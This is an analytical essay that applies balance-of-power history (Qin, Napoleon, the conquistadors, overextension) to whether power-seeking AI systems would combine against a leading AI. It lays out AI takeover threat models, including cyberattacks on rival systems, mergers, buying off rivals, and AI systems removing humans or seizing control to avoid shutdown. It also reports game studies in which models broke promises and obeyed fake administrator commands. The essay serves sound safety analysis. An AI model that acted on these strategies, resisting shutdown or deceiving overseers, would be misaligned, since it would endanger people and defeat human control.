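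Hui points to several differences between Qin and revolutionary France. Qin had copied familiar reforms and didn't look especially threatening for decades, whereas France alarmed everyone at once. The states Qin conquered had well-organised governments, so it could turn them into provinces, but many of the states France conquered were harder to absorb. Britain was also rich enough to pay France's enemies and tempt away its allies.

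The most important difference between Napoleon and Qin may be that Napoleon needed troops from the states he defeated. He took about 600,000 men into Russia, and allies supplied half of them. Hui notes that Qin raised the same number against Chu from its own population, although France alone may have had more people than all the warring states of China combined. Ancient army figures are often exaggerated, but Qin clearly didn't depend on allies. Napoleon couldn't massacre an Austrian army whose troops he would need later. Austria lost to France four times between 1797 and 1809 and survived to join the coalition that won, while Qin's enemies had far fewer chances to recover from defeat.

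### Newcomers at the edge of the system

Europe's coalitions could also get help from states outside the old centre of the system. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that new powers on the margins, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly saved the European balance. A state that dominated the middle of Europe could tax, occupy or dismember its neighbours, but it couldn't easily stop Russia from growing across northern Asia or the United States from growing across North America. Even after beating its neighbours, it faced rivals that it had never had a chance to weaken.

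Expansion can itself create newcomers. Kaufman and colleagues describe how an empire that absorbs the states on its border comes into contact with the tribes beyond them. Pressure from the empire gives these tribes a reason to organise as states and copy its methods, so they may become stronger opponents than if the empire had left them alone.

But a newcomer can also end the independence of the states in the system it enters. An outside power is useful to a coalition because the dominant state can't control it, but the coalition may be unable to control it after the victory for the same reason. Around 201 BCE, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, which they saw as the main threat to their independence. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece. Qin also came from the edge of its system.

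### The conquistadors and their allies

The most extreme newcomers were the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, discussed three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo argued that a small group that is good at exploiting local divisions can sometimes take over a large region with only a moderate lead in technology and a tiny share of the region's resources.

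Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, too few to defeat the Aztec Empire on their own. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for generations, first attacked the Spaniards and then joined them. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés commanded fewer than about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many on the defeated side were willing to help the Spaniards.

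Tlaxcala acted almost exactly as balance-of-power theory recommends when it joined a coalition with the Spaniards against the Aztecs, the strongest state it knew. The Spaniards looked like useful auxiliaries because there were so few of them and they had no obvious way to rule Mexico. Nobody in Tlaxcala could know how many more ships would follow. A state that judged threats by army size would have seen the Aztecs as the main danger until they fell.

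The main objection to treating this as a precedent is that the Spaniards owed their success mainly to disease, which clever diplomacy could not have replaced. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, months before the siege, and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the previous Inca ruler and so started the war over the succession. Over the following decades, disease killed so many people that driving the Spaniards out became much harder.

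Smallpox also killed Tlaxcalans, so it weakened both sides of the war in Mexico. Kokotajlo's third case also helps separate the two explanations. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, in a region whose people had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. Superior ships, cannon and local allies were enough to take important ports and dominate much of the trade between them, but he did not conquer any of the large inland empires. So the clearest case without an epidemic is also the one in which the least territory was conquered, which is roughly what we would expect if the objection were right.

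These three men are also famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. The conquests of Mexico and Peru still show that a small force can get most of its strength from the enemies of the leading state. They are much weaker evidence about how often this strategy works, or how far the conquerors would have got without smallpox.

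### Takeovers of the reachable world

Qin defeated every serious rival within the group of states that could fight one another, and its ruler claimed authority over "all under heaven". It didn't conquer Rome or Persia, but its armies had no practical way of reaching them. The absence of a global empire in 221 BCE therefore reflects the limits of transport more than the strength of coalitions.

Regional conquests are therefore the fairer test of whether coalitions stop takeovers, and there have been many. Gilpin claimed that the recurring pattern in every known civilisation was for one state to unify the system under its rule. This is too strong for Europe after the fall of Rome, but it describes China, the ancient Middle East and the Mediterranean fairly well.

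If "reachable" just means "as far as the empire got", the argument is circular, because every empire conquered its whole reachable world by definition and no coalition or distance could count as having stopped it. A better test, used by Kaufman and colleagues, is whether states have to take one another's behaviour into account when they make decisions. Rome had to take Parthia into account, so Parthia belonged to Rome's system and Rome's control was incomplete. No comparable rival remained in Qin's system after 221 BCE.

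Conquering a system of states is also easier than keeping it. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, only fifteen years after its final victory. But the old states did not permanently regain their independence, because the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using the administration Qin had left behind.

Since the nineteenth century, steamships, railways and telegraphs have joined the separate regional systems into a single global one. The strongest state therefore has more potential opponents than Qin had, which makes a complete takeover harder. But if the existing states failed to stop a takeover, no outside state could grow stronger out of reach, as Russia did in the eighteenth century.

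## Whether AI systems would combine against the strongest of them

Coalitions of states stopped Napoleon but failed to stop Qin. If people build several power-seeking AI systems and one becomes stronger than the rest, the others might try to combine against it. One argument is that they would succeed, and more reliably than kings have.

The argument has four premises. First, several AI systems reach a similar level at about the same time. Second, the leading system can beat any single rival, but not several of them together. Third, the rivals understand that if they wait, the leader will use its lead to get further ahead. Fourth, they can agree on a joint response before the leader becomes stronger than all of them combined. If all four are true, the rivals form a coalition against any system that gets too strong, and the world stays multipolar.

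In games of conquest, players tend to combine against whoever is ahead, and after enough rounds of this they often form two blocs of about equal strength. They can do this because they communicate easily and all want to win. Real rulers found it harder because their messengers were slow and they cared about their dynasty, their religion and their enemies at home as well as about relative power. Advanced AI systems might be more like the players than the rulers in these respects.

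Still, foresight isn't enough if the other premises fail. Qin's neighbours also understood the danger, and they discussed an alliance for a century before Qin conquered them.

### What a lead of three months is worth

People in the AI industry tend to measure a lead in time, but a coalition has to match the leader's strength. A three-month lead gives the leader a larger advantage in strength when AI systems are improving faster.

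Suppose every system doubles in strength once a year. A leader three months ahead is then 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as strong as each rival, and any two rivals together are stronger than it. If strength doubles every month instead, the same three months make the leader eight times as strong as each rival, and four rivals together have half its strength. In general, a leader is stronger than *n* equal rivals combined once its lead is longer than log₂ *n* doubling times, which is two doubling times for four rivals and three for eight.

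Faster progress for everyone therefore favours the leader, even if its rivals fall no further behind in months. Adding rivals helps surprisingly little, because doubling their number offsets only one more doubling by the leader.

Evidence on the current pace is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from the developer Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

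According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview that The News International covered in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help has offset a slowdown that harder problems would otherwise have caused.

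A difference in speed between developers would matter more than a general acceleration. If two developers start level, and one's systems double in strength every three months while the other's double every six, the faster developer's systems will be four times as strong as the other's after a year. The reports don't establish that developers are improving at different speeds. METR looked at well-specified tasks and Google DeepMind used an internal index, so their results can't be compared directly. The results are also about companies, whose staff still direct most of the work, and a gap between companies may not carry over to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

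*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects even a small lead to become impossible to close. In this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the best system makes the fastest progress, so its lead grows faster and faster.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several good reasons to doubt that a lead in research would turn directly into a military victory. Spies might pass the leader's discoveries to its rivals. Even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. And James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent opponent would struggle to overcome. These reasons are less reassuring about an attack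 that doesn't require manufacturing.

### Attacking before the others can defend themselves

A cyberattack might disable a rival AI system for good, in which case the timing of the attack would matter more than total strength. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this case in a draft about whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future.

In the simplest version, two power-seeking systems develop one after the other. The leader needs some time to prepare and launch its attack (the *attack time*). Its rival starts later (the *lag time*) and needs some time to put up a defence (the *defence time*). The leader wins if

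attack time < lag time + defence time

The right-hand side is the rival's response time, counted from the day the leader can start preparing. In the model, both systems take equally long to develop, so development time makes no difference.

If the leading system is 60 days ahead of its rival and needs 6 days to prepare an attack, it strikes on day 6. The rival needs 3 days to prepare a defence, so it would not have been safe until day 63, and only one system survives. If the leader is 15 days ahead and needs 30 days to prepare, then with the same defence time the rival is safe on day 18 and the attack on day 30 fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use these numbers as averages and let each vary a little. A single survivor is then almost certain in the first case and has a chance of about 0.3% in the second.

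Under this inequality, the leader wins without a head start if defending takes longer than attacking. It also wins if its head start is longer than the attack takes, however quickly the others can defend.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack is often quicker than defense, at least in cyber conflicts where neither side has invested much. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only 1% of the time. But a defender with enough money and time to find and fix all 100 leaves the attacker nothing to exploit, so heavy investment may shift the advantage to the defender.

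Additional rivals make a takeover harder, because the leader has to win every one of these races. Suppose again that attacks take 6 days and defences 3, and that three rivals lag by 60, 40 and 2 days. The leader disables the first two, but the third has its defence ready on day 5, a day before the attack is complete. The leader also has to divide its resources among three attacks. And a system that doesn't know whether it is in front has a further reason to defend, since another system's attack may already be under way.

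An attack also has to be worth the risk. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 20%. If its rivals would punish a failed attack enough to make failure worth 0, it should attack only if its chance is above 60%. A coalition could therefore protect its members without fighting, as long as the leader believes that some of them would survive to retaliate.

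However, each rival in the model defends only itself, so the model doesn't include coalitions. A completed defence works against every attacker. Real rivals might shorten the defence time by sharing what they know about the leader's methods, or lengthen it by waiting for one another to act. More broadly, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) criticizes analyses that pit one attacker against one defender, because when many actors hold some of the power, their safety also depends on the rules and institutions they share.

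### Whether the rivals would see it coming

A coalition also has to know whom to oppose. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that current assessments are imprecise. Two governments, or two AI systems, could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and one of them may already have suffered a cyberattack without noticing.

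Competition gives a leader reasons to hide its progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The reason is sensible, but the redactions also make it harder for others to tell how far behind they are. An AI system planning a takeover would have a much stronger motive for secrecy.

Uncertainty about relative strength can restrain a leader. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system that might be behind would be foolish to attack. But the same uncertainty mostly hinders a coalition, because its members may combine against the wrong rival. In 284 BCE, states that Qin would later conquer made this mistake when they crushed Qi instead of Qin. AI systems that can't measure one another's strength could make it much faster.

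### Promises that AI systems could keep

Even if the rivals have enough time and agree on who the leader is, they have to trust one another. AI systems might do this much better than states, which can't prove what they will do next year. Because an AI system is a program, another system could in principle read it and run copies of it in test situations to find out how it would behave once its partners had disarmed.

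Such inspection may be very hard, because the program consists largely of billions of numbers and nobody yet knows how to read a system's goals off them reliably. A system might also recognise the tests, or show its partners one version and run another. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, cites results showing that when an agent sees only part of its world, finding its best plan can in general take more computation than any practical computer can do. Checking whether a system has an incentive to seize power might be at least as hard. But these are worst-case results, and two systems that wanted to cooperate could make themselves easier to check.

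They could also build a new system together. Both would examine its code from the start, then hand it control of their weapons, and it would enforce the treaty. Neither would have to trust the other afterwards. The danger would come during the handover, when one side might give up all its weapons while the other kept some.

AI systems could also merge by replacing themselves with one successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. If systems with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 merged in proportion to their strength, the successor would give their goals weights of 25%, 33% and 42%. After the victory, no separate members would remain to betray one another. A merger would even make it possible for systems with strengths of 2, 4 and 7 to combine against one with a strength of 10, where their coalition failed because the other members feared its strongest member.

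The leader can merge too. If it has a strength of 10 and its opponents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, it can form a majority with any one of them, whereas they need all three to form one without it. Political scientists measure this kind of advantage with the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which considers every order in which the four could join a group one at a time and counts how often each of them turns the group into a majority. The leader does so in half of the orders and each of the others in a sixth, although the leader has only 45% of the total strength.

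A technology that lets weak AI systems trust one another also lets them trust the leader. This takes away their best reason to refuse to join the leader, which is the fear of being its next victim. The technology may therefore help a dominant bloc at least as much as it helps the opposition.

Binding promises might instead make fighting pointless. All four systems could agree to divide resources in proportion to their strength and never attack each other. The systems with strengths 10 and 3 could together break the agreement and seize the 9 units that belong to the other two. But if the war destroyed more than 9 units, the attackers would have less between them than before.

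Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they doubt that agreements between AI systems would hold. Each system would know things about its own strength that the others didn't, and would have reasons to lie about them. A leader that had extracted concessions would still gain by attacking, and would gain even more if the concessions had made it stronger. Developers could give AI systems a drive to tell the truth and keep bargains, but all the competing developers would have to do it.

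### Buying off the opposition

A leader that can't merge with its rivals, or doesn't want to, might offer them a share of resources to stay neutral. How much it must offer depends on what they want and how well they expect a fight to go. Suppose a system thinks that a coalition against the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and would then give it a quarter of all resources. If it values each extra unit equally, that prospect is worth 15% of all resources to it, so it would accept 16% to stay neutral. A system with modest goals would accept much less. If 5% is nearly all it can use, it would prefer a certain 5% to a 60% chance of 25%.

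Amadori and colleagues report that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed something similar for states. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race for advanced AI, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits, and a guarantee that nobody will interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting limits on AI.

A guarantee from the strongest AI system that it would not harm the others could keep them from combining against it only if they believed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a country that expects overwhelming power would find it difficult to make such a guarantee believable. A penalty that would deter the country today may no longer deter it once it has that power. If AI made its economy a hundred times larger, a fine of 10% of today's output would cost it a tenth of a percent of its new output. Its leaders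 may also be replaced, or may want more as they become able to get more. This problem could be worse for AI systems, because developers can retrain them and some may be able to alter themselves.

But Patell and Guest also argue that reassurance doesn't have to be perfect. If an adversary already doubts that anyone can get a decisive strategic advantage, or that this particular country would use one to destroy it, a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. They welcome this because they want to avoid war between nuclear powers, but an aggressive leader could exploit the same willingness to be reassured. Chu believed Qin's false promise of 600 *li* of land long enough to abandon its alliance with Qi.

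### How language models behave in multi-player games

Researchers have begun to put language models into games of negotiation and conflict, and the results give some idea of whether current AI systems behave as the coalition argument predicts.

The board game Diplomacy comes closest to the situation in the argument. Seven powers negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and because armies are equally strong, taking a defended territory usually requires support from another unit. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the game. In the main test, the model under study played France in 20 games, and Devstral-Small, a small model, played the other six powers.

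Relations between a power and the rest typically got worse as its army grew, but it is unclear whose ratings fell. The article's text describes how the other powers rated the growing one, which would mean they became wary of it, as balancing requires. A chart caption instead describes how the growing power rated the others, which would mean only that it came to see them as enemies.

Other players' wariness didn't reliably stop a leader from winning. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games of Diplomacy as France to winning 9 of 10. The other players should have combined against such an aggressive leader, but if they did, they usually lost.

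Broken promises may be part of the reason. Duffy and colleagues used another language model to judge whether four models kept their promises, and found that the models broke between 35% and 51% of them on average. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of their promises to support another power's units, which is help a coalition depends on. Some of these failures were probably due to incompetence, since the models often wrote support orders that the rules don't allow.

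Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a coalition could be broken up. They set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies worked 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. The recipients all ran on one small model, Mistral-Small, and a stronger model might have ignored the fake commands. But Turkey only had to send messages, whereas Qin had to pay bribes.

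OpenAI's o3, a strong model, stayed on good terms with the others while it built a large army. It clearly beat Kimi-K2 when Duffy and colleagues turned negotiation off, but only barely when negotiation was on. They suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. A leader that behaves this way might avoid opposition for a long time, as Europe's sea powers did, but grow more slowly.

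In a much simpler game, adding a player made peace less likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which each player chose every round to attack or do nothing. Players did best if they attacked while the others did nothing, and worst if they did nothing while someone else attacked. Any attack ended the game. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules.

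| Rules | Share of games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Most wars began in the first round, and in 33 of the 65 three-player wars everyone attacked at once. That looks like a rush to strike first, with no sign of two players uniting against the third. But the players were equal, so there was no leader to unite against, and Chupilkin let players exchange messages only in two-player games. The results do support one premise of the coalition argument, that AI systems benefit from being able to talk. Results also varied widely by model. Anthropic's Sonnet started no wars under the basic two-player rules, while 96% of GPT-5's games across all the rules ended in war.

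Models may be hard to intimidate into joining the stronger side. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. But each game had only two powers, so neither could form a coalition or seek protection from a third.

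Models seem to tend to recommend balancing when they advise states. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models from 2024 what states should do in 100 scenarios about alliances, and balancing was the most common answer. But each scenario offered only balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning, buck-passing or a bid for dominance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the share of balancing.

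Balancing also takes resources, and some models may leave others to supply them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models could contribute tokens to a common pool. Without communication or a manager, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. If these habits carried over to a real threat, a coalition of Claudes might hold together, while Qwens would not form one. A mixed coalition would face Olson's problem, because the less cooperative members would benefit from the others' contributions without doing their share.

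Games with fixed rules can test whether models keep promises and resist manipulation, but they reveal little about a race between advanced AI systems, because the rules fix the factors that would matter most in one. In Diplomacy, everyone can see every army, and no power can double its forces overnight, copy itself or merge with another. The models also play roles a prompt assigns them, with nothing of their own at stake, and many are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more informative experiment would start the same models from two positions, one with a clear leader and one without, and count how many attacks shift towards the leader.

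### Coordination without a treaty

AI systems may not need formal agreements to act together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that aggressively exploits others' habits undermines itself, because the others change those habits. In one of the paper's examples, AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. A dominant AI system would meet this kind of resistance even if its rivals never communicated.

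The same kind of adaptation can produce collusion. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each algorithm adapted to how the others responded to its prices.

Language models can also collude by talking to each other. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies competing models in a card game and sorts their messages into categories such as affirming an alliance, revealing one's cards and choosing whom to eliminate. Members of a coalition against the strongest AI system would send the same kinds of messages, except those about cards. But models that can form a coalition won't necessarily target the strongest system.

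AI systems might combine against a rival that is not the strongest. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that had to elect a leader were told which family of models they belonged to, sometimes falsely, and formed blocs along family lines. One agent ran on Qwen but was told in its prompt that it was a Gemma model, and it campaigned for a "unified GPT front" against a coalition led by Qwen. This is only an anecdote from one log, but it suggests that AI systems might choose allies by label, much as people do. If copies of one model recognised one another as family, the system with the most copies could start with a bloc already in place.

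### Humans as partners, prize or weakest member

A balance of power among AI systems might not protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. Humans own the land, power stations and data centres that AI systems would want, and rival systems might divide these up in the same way. Saklakov notes that two AI systems that don't care about human welfare might either cooperate against humans or compete with each other.

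Competition between AI systems could deter one of them from seizing control. In Saklakov's basic model, a single AI system gains 1 unit of reward per step, values each later step 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance per step that humans will shut it down. Staying under human control is worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus what it loses by fighting humans, so it does better by seizing control if that loss is less than about 49 units. A hostile rival increases the loss, because the rival could attack while the system is fighting humans. An agreement between the two systems would reduce it again.

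Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer with several AI systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome when a single system takes over. With many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humans could gain influence in a larger coalition, as small states sometimes do. This is reassuring only if the other nine-tenths don't form a coalition of their own. They also accept that a long war among AI systems could kill many bystanders.

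How weak humans can be and still survive depends on the other members of the group. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 4, 5 and 6, humans have 2, and nobody can make binding promises. Under the rule that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out for juntas, the humans would combine with the two weaker AI systems and survive. Together the three have 11 of the 17 units of strength, which is enough to remove the strongest system, and none of them could then overpower the other two.

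If human strength falls to 0.5, that alliance stops working, because the AI system with strength 5 is now stronger than the system with strength 4 and the humans combined. In every other trio that includes the humans, one member is also stronger than the other two combined. The three AI systems are stable without the humans, so they remove them.

Humans would start in a strong position because they control the chips and electricity that AI systems run on. That position would weaken as AI systems took over more of the work. Binding promises could help, because an AI partner might then keep its word to people who had become too weak to enforce it. But humans can't read an AI system's program as well as another AI system could. They would also have to get the promise and find a way to check it while they still had something to offer in return.

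## Overextension: the costs of distance and of disloyal subordinates

An empire can stop growing even if no rivals combine against it. *Overextension* is expansion past the point where holding a gain takes more resources than it yields, and the word covers two problems. First, distant places take a lot of resources to reach and hold. Second, a ruler can't be everywhere, so he has to rely on other people to conquer and govern, and they may have their own goals. A good road makes distant places easier to reach and hold, but a rebellious general can also use it to march on the capital.

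### How strength fades with distance

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding gave the standard account of how distance limits power. An army is strongest near its base and weakens as it marches away, because it has to bring its food, guard the road behind it and leave its sick along the way. The *loss-of-strength gradient* is the rate at which usable power falls with distance from the base. Anderton and Carter (2012), in *Geography and Technology of Conflict*, note that a rebel group's base might be a hideout in the jungle or the mountains.

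Suppose two powers with strengths of 100 and 60 are 600 km apart, and each loses 0.1 units of strength for every kilometre it advances from home. At a point *x* km from the stronger power, that power has a strength of 100 − 0.1*x*. The weaker power has travelled 600 − *x* km to reach the same point, so it has 60 − 0.1(600 − *x*), which simplifies to 0.1*x*. The two strengths are equal, at 50 each, when *x* is 500, so the border settles 500 km from the stronger power and 100 km from the weaker one. If the stronger power advances to its opponent's capital, it arrives with a strength of 40 against the opponent's 60.

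If both sides then get railways, which halve the loss to 0.05 per kilometre, the stronger power reaches the capital with 70 against the defender's 60 and conquers the weaker power. Although the railways help both armies equally, they reduce the protection that distance gave the weaker power. In general, the weaker power survives if the distance multiplied by the loss per kilometre is greater than the gap between the two powers' strengths at home. The gap here is 40, so over 600 kilometres the loss has to be more than about 0.067 per kilometre.

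A forward base can substitute for a much larger army. With the original loss of 0.1, the stronger power would need a strength of more than 120 at home to take the capital. From a well-supplied base 100 km from the capital, it would need just over 70. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) explain in *Risk Distance* that Boulding drew a similar lesson for the Cold War, arguing that the United States would gain more relative strength by stationing forces in Europe than by enlarging its total arsenal. They also distinguish distance on a map from the time and money it takes to cover it. Rome could reach much of the Mediterranean coast more cheaply than places a few hundred kilometres inland, because moving grain by ship cost far less than moving it by cart.

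The gradient also suggests where wars happen. Buhaug's *Dude, Where's My Conflict* (2010) argues that fighting should occur where the two sides can bring comparable strength to bear, and that a defender who is weaker even at home should give in without a fight. Political scientists still disagree about whether equal or unequal powers are more likely to clash. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that leaving out the gradient misrepresents relative power. In the example, the two powers are unequal at home and equal at the border, so comparing only their total strength would miss where they are most likely to fight.

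By 1965 Boulding thought that cheap transport and long-range weapons had made distance matter much less. According to a Military Wiki entry, K. Webb replied in 2007 that such reductions are temporary and that air power hasn't permanently replaced ground troops stationed near the fighting. How much distance matters may depend on what the attacker wants. A missile can destroy a city on another continent, but taxing a city there still requires people on the ground.

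### Napoleon's march to Moscow

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer and military historian who served with the Russian army in 1812, later calculated how many men Napoleon had lost because of the distance his army had to cover. Napoleon's central army crossed the river Niemen into Russia on 24 June with 301,000 men. By mid-August, near Smolensk, it had 182,000. It had sent 13,500 men elsewhere and lost the other 105,500.

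Clausewitz attributed at most 10,000 of these losses to battle, and there had been only two significant engagements. The other 95,000 or so men, nearly a third of the army, had fallen sick or dropped behind in 52 days. This was in summer, so the Russian winter was not a cause. About 90,000 men remained when the army entered Moscow in September, after a very bloody battle at Borodino. It had lost more than 200 men per kilometre over some 900 km.

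Boulding's straight line describes this march fairly well, but it leaves out the wait in Moscow and the retreat. Napoleon waited in Moscow for five weeks for Tsar Alexander to make peace, but Alexander didn't reply. Napoleon couldn't feed his army through a winter so far from its base, and most of the men who had survived the advance died or were captured on the way back.

The gradient depends on the army as well as on the terrain. The Mongols conquered most of the Russian principalities between 1237 and 1240, largely in winter, in a land where another invader's supply system failed. They used frozen rivers as roads, and their horses could dig through snow for grass.

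### When commitments outgrow the economy

Some powers hold distant places for generations but still weaken. The historian Paul Kennedy called this *imperial overstretch* in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A great power needs wealth to pay for the armies that protect it. If its rivals catch up, it has to spend more to guard the same frontiers. Money spent on garrisons can't go into canals, factories or schools, so the economy grows more slowly and the next generation can less easily afford the same commitments.

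Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year, while military spending starts at 5% of output and grows at 4% a year. Military spending reaches 10% of output after about 36 years and 20% after about 71. Philip II of Spain, one of Kennedy's main examples, had silver from the Americas and still defaulted on his debts four times, because he was fighting in too many places at once.

The thesis is easier to apply to a power that has already declined than to one that hasn't, because Kennedy gives no level of spending at which a state becomes overstretched. A high level may be harmless. The United States spent heavily on defence during the Cold War and outlasted the Soviet Union. Kennedy's mechanism depends on military spending crowding out investment, which is less likely in a fast-growing economy.

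Kaufman and colleagues explain that, in Gilpin's theory, early conquests are often profitable because a larger state can defend each subject more cheaply and collect the tolls that its neighbours used to charge. But the empire's military and economic techniques gradually spread to its opponents, which raises its costs even if it never spends too much. If one imperial soldier could once beat three raiders, and the raiders then copy his weapons and drill and become his equals, the empire must pay three times as many soldiers to defend the same frontier.

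Conquered people can also become harder to rule. Kaufman and colleagues note that people with a strong local identity are likely to resist and rebel more often. An empire that expands into such regions may have to keep its army there after the war instead of using it for the next conquest as planned.

### Whether conquest pays

If conquered people resist hard enough, an invader may never recover the cost of occupying them. But the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a sufficiently ruthless invader could suppress resistance and extract a great deal, even from a modern industrial country. Many scholars had believed that occupying any such country would lose money, because nationalism would lead to strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war. Liberman studied five occupations, including the Nazi occupation of Western Europe, the Japanese empire and the Soviet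 empire in Eastern Europe. According to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, he estimated that a reluctant vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

The reviewer complained that Liberman defined profit too narrowly. His definition leaves out the cost of the war itself and anything other states do in response, and he accepted that conquest usually isn't profitable once those are included. His argument therefore makes counter-coalitions more important, because if occupation by itself can be profitable, potential conquerors need some other reason not to invade.

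Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, made two good objections to Liberman's evidence. One is that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit, and some of the things that make a country easy to conquer also make it easy to occupy. The Nazis extracted a lot from France, which had fallen in six weeks, but they might have found Britain much harder to exploit, for the same reasons they never conquered it.

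Brooks's other objection concerns the Soviet empire, the only one of Liberman's cases that lasted long past the Second World War. The Soviet Union stripped East Germany of a great deal just after the war. But Brooks cites an estimate that the empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with almost two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report that shocked the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Brooks argues that these costs were a main reason the Soviet leadership let Eastern Europe go. This is a fairly clear case of overextension, because no foreign army drove the Soviets out.

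Brooks also argues that the richest countries have become less rewarding to conquer. Their firms spread production over many countries, rely on alliances with foreign firms, invest abroad easily and depend increasingly on knowledge. A conqueror who seized a coalfield in 1914 got the coal, but one who seizes a factory that assembles parts from nine countries may not get the parts, and the factory's engineers may leave. Brooks doesn't consider any of these changes decisive alone, and the argument covers only the most advanced economies.

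Conquest has become rarer since 1945, but economics may not be the main reason. *Holding the World Together* (Schultz 2025) examines whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's rise and American retrenchment could make conquest more common again. These events shouldn't change much if states stopped seizing land because it no longer made them rich, but the decline may be easier to reverse if it depended on the United States and a widely shared norm against conquest.

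In farming societies, where wealth came mostly from land, conquest was probably profitable for a long time. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found that European states that grew through war between 1490 and 1790 tended to keep growing. Many earlier empires must have stopped expanding for some reason other than poor returns.

### Generals, governors, tax collectors and heirs

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why the ancient Egyptians never ruled the world. Millidge's answer was that the pharaoh couldn't do the conquering alone. The general he appointed might decide to become pharaoh, and the officials he sent to the new province might keep its taxes. On this view, a large empire should do better than a small one for as long as its ruler can keep such people in line. (Millidge thinks an AI system might escape the difficulty by sending out copies of itself.)

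The *delegation problem* is the risk that those who act for a ruler or owner pursue their own ends. Economists call it the principal-agent problem. It arises because subordinates have different goals from their superiors and know things their superiors don't.

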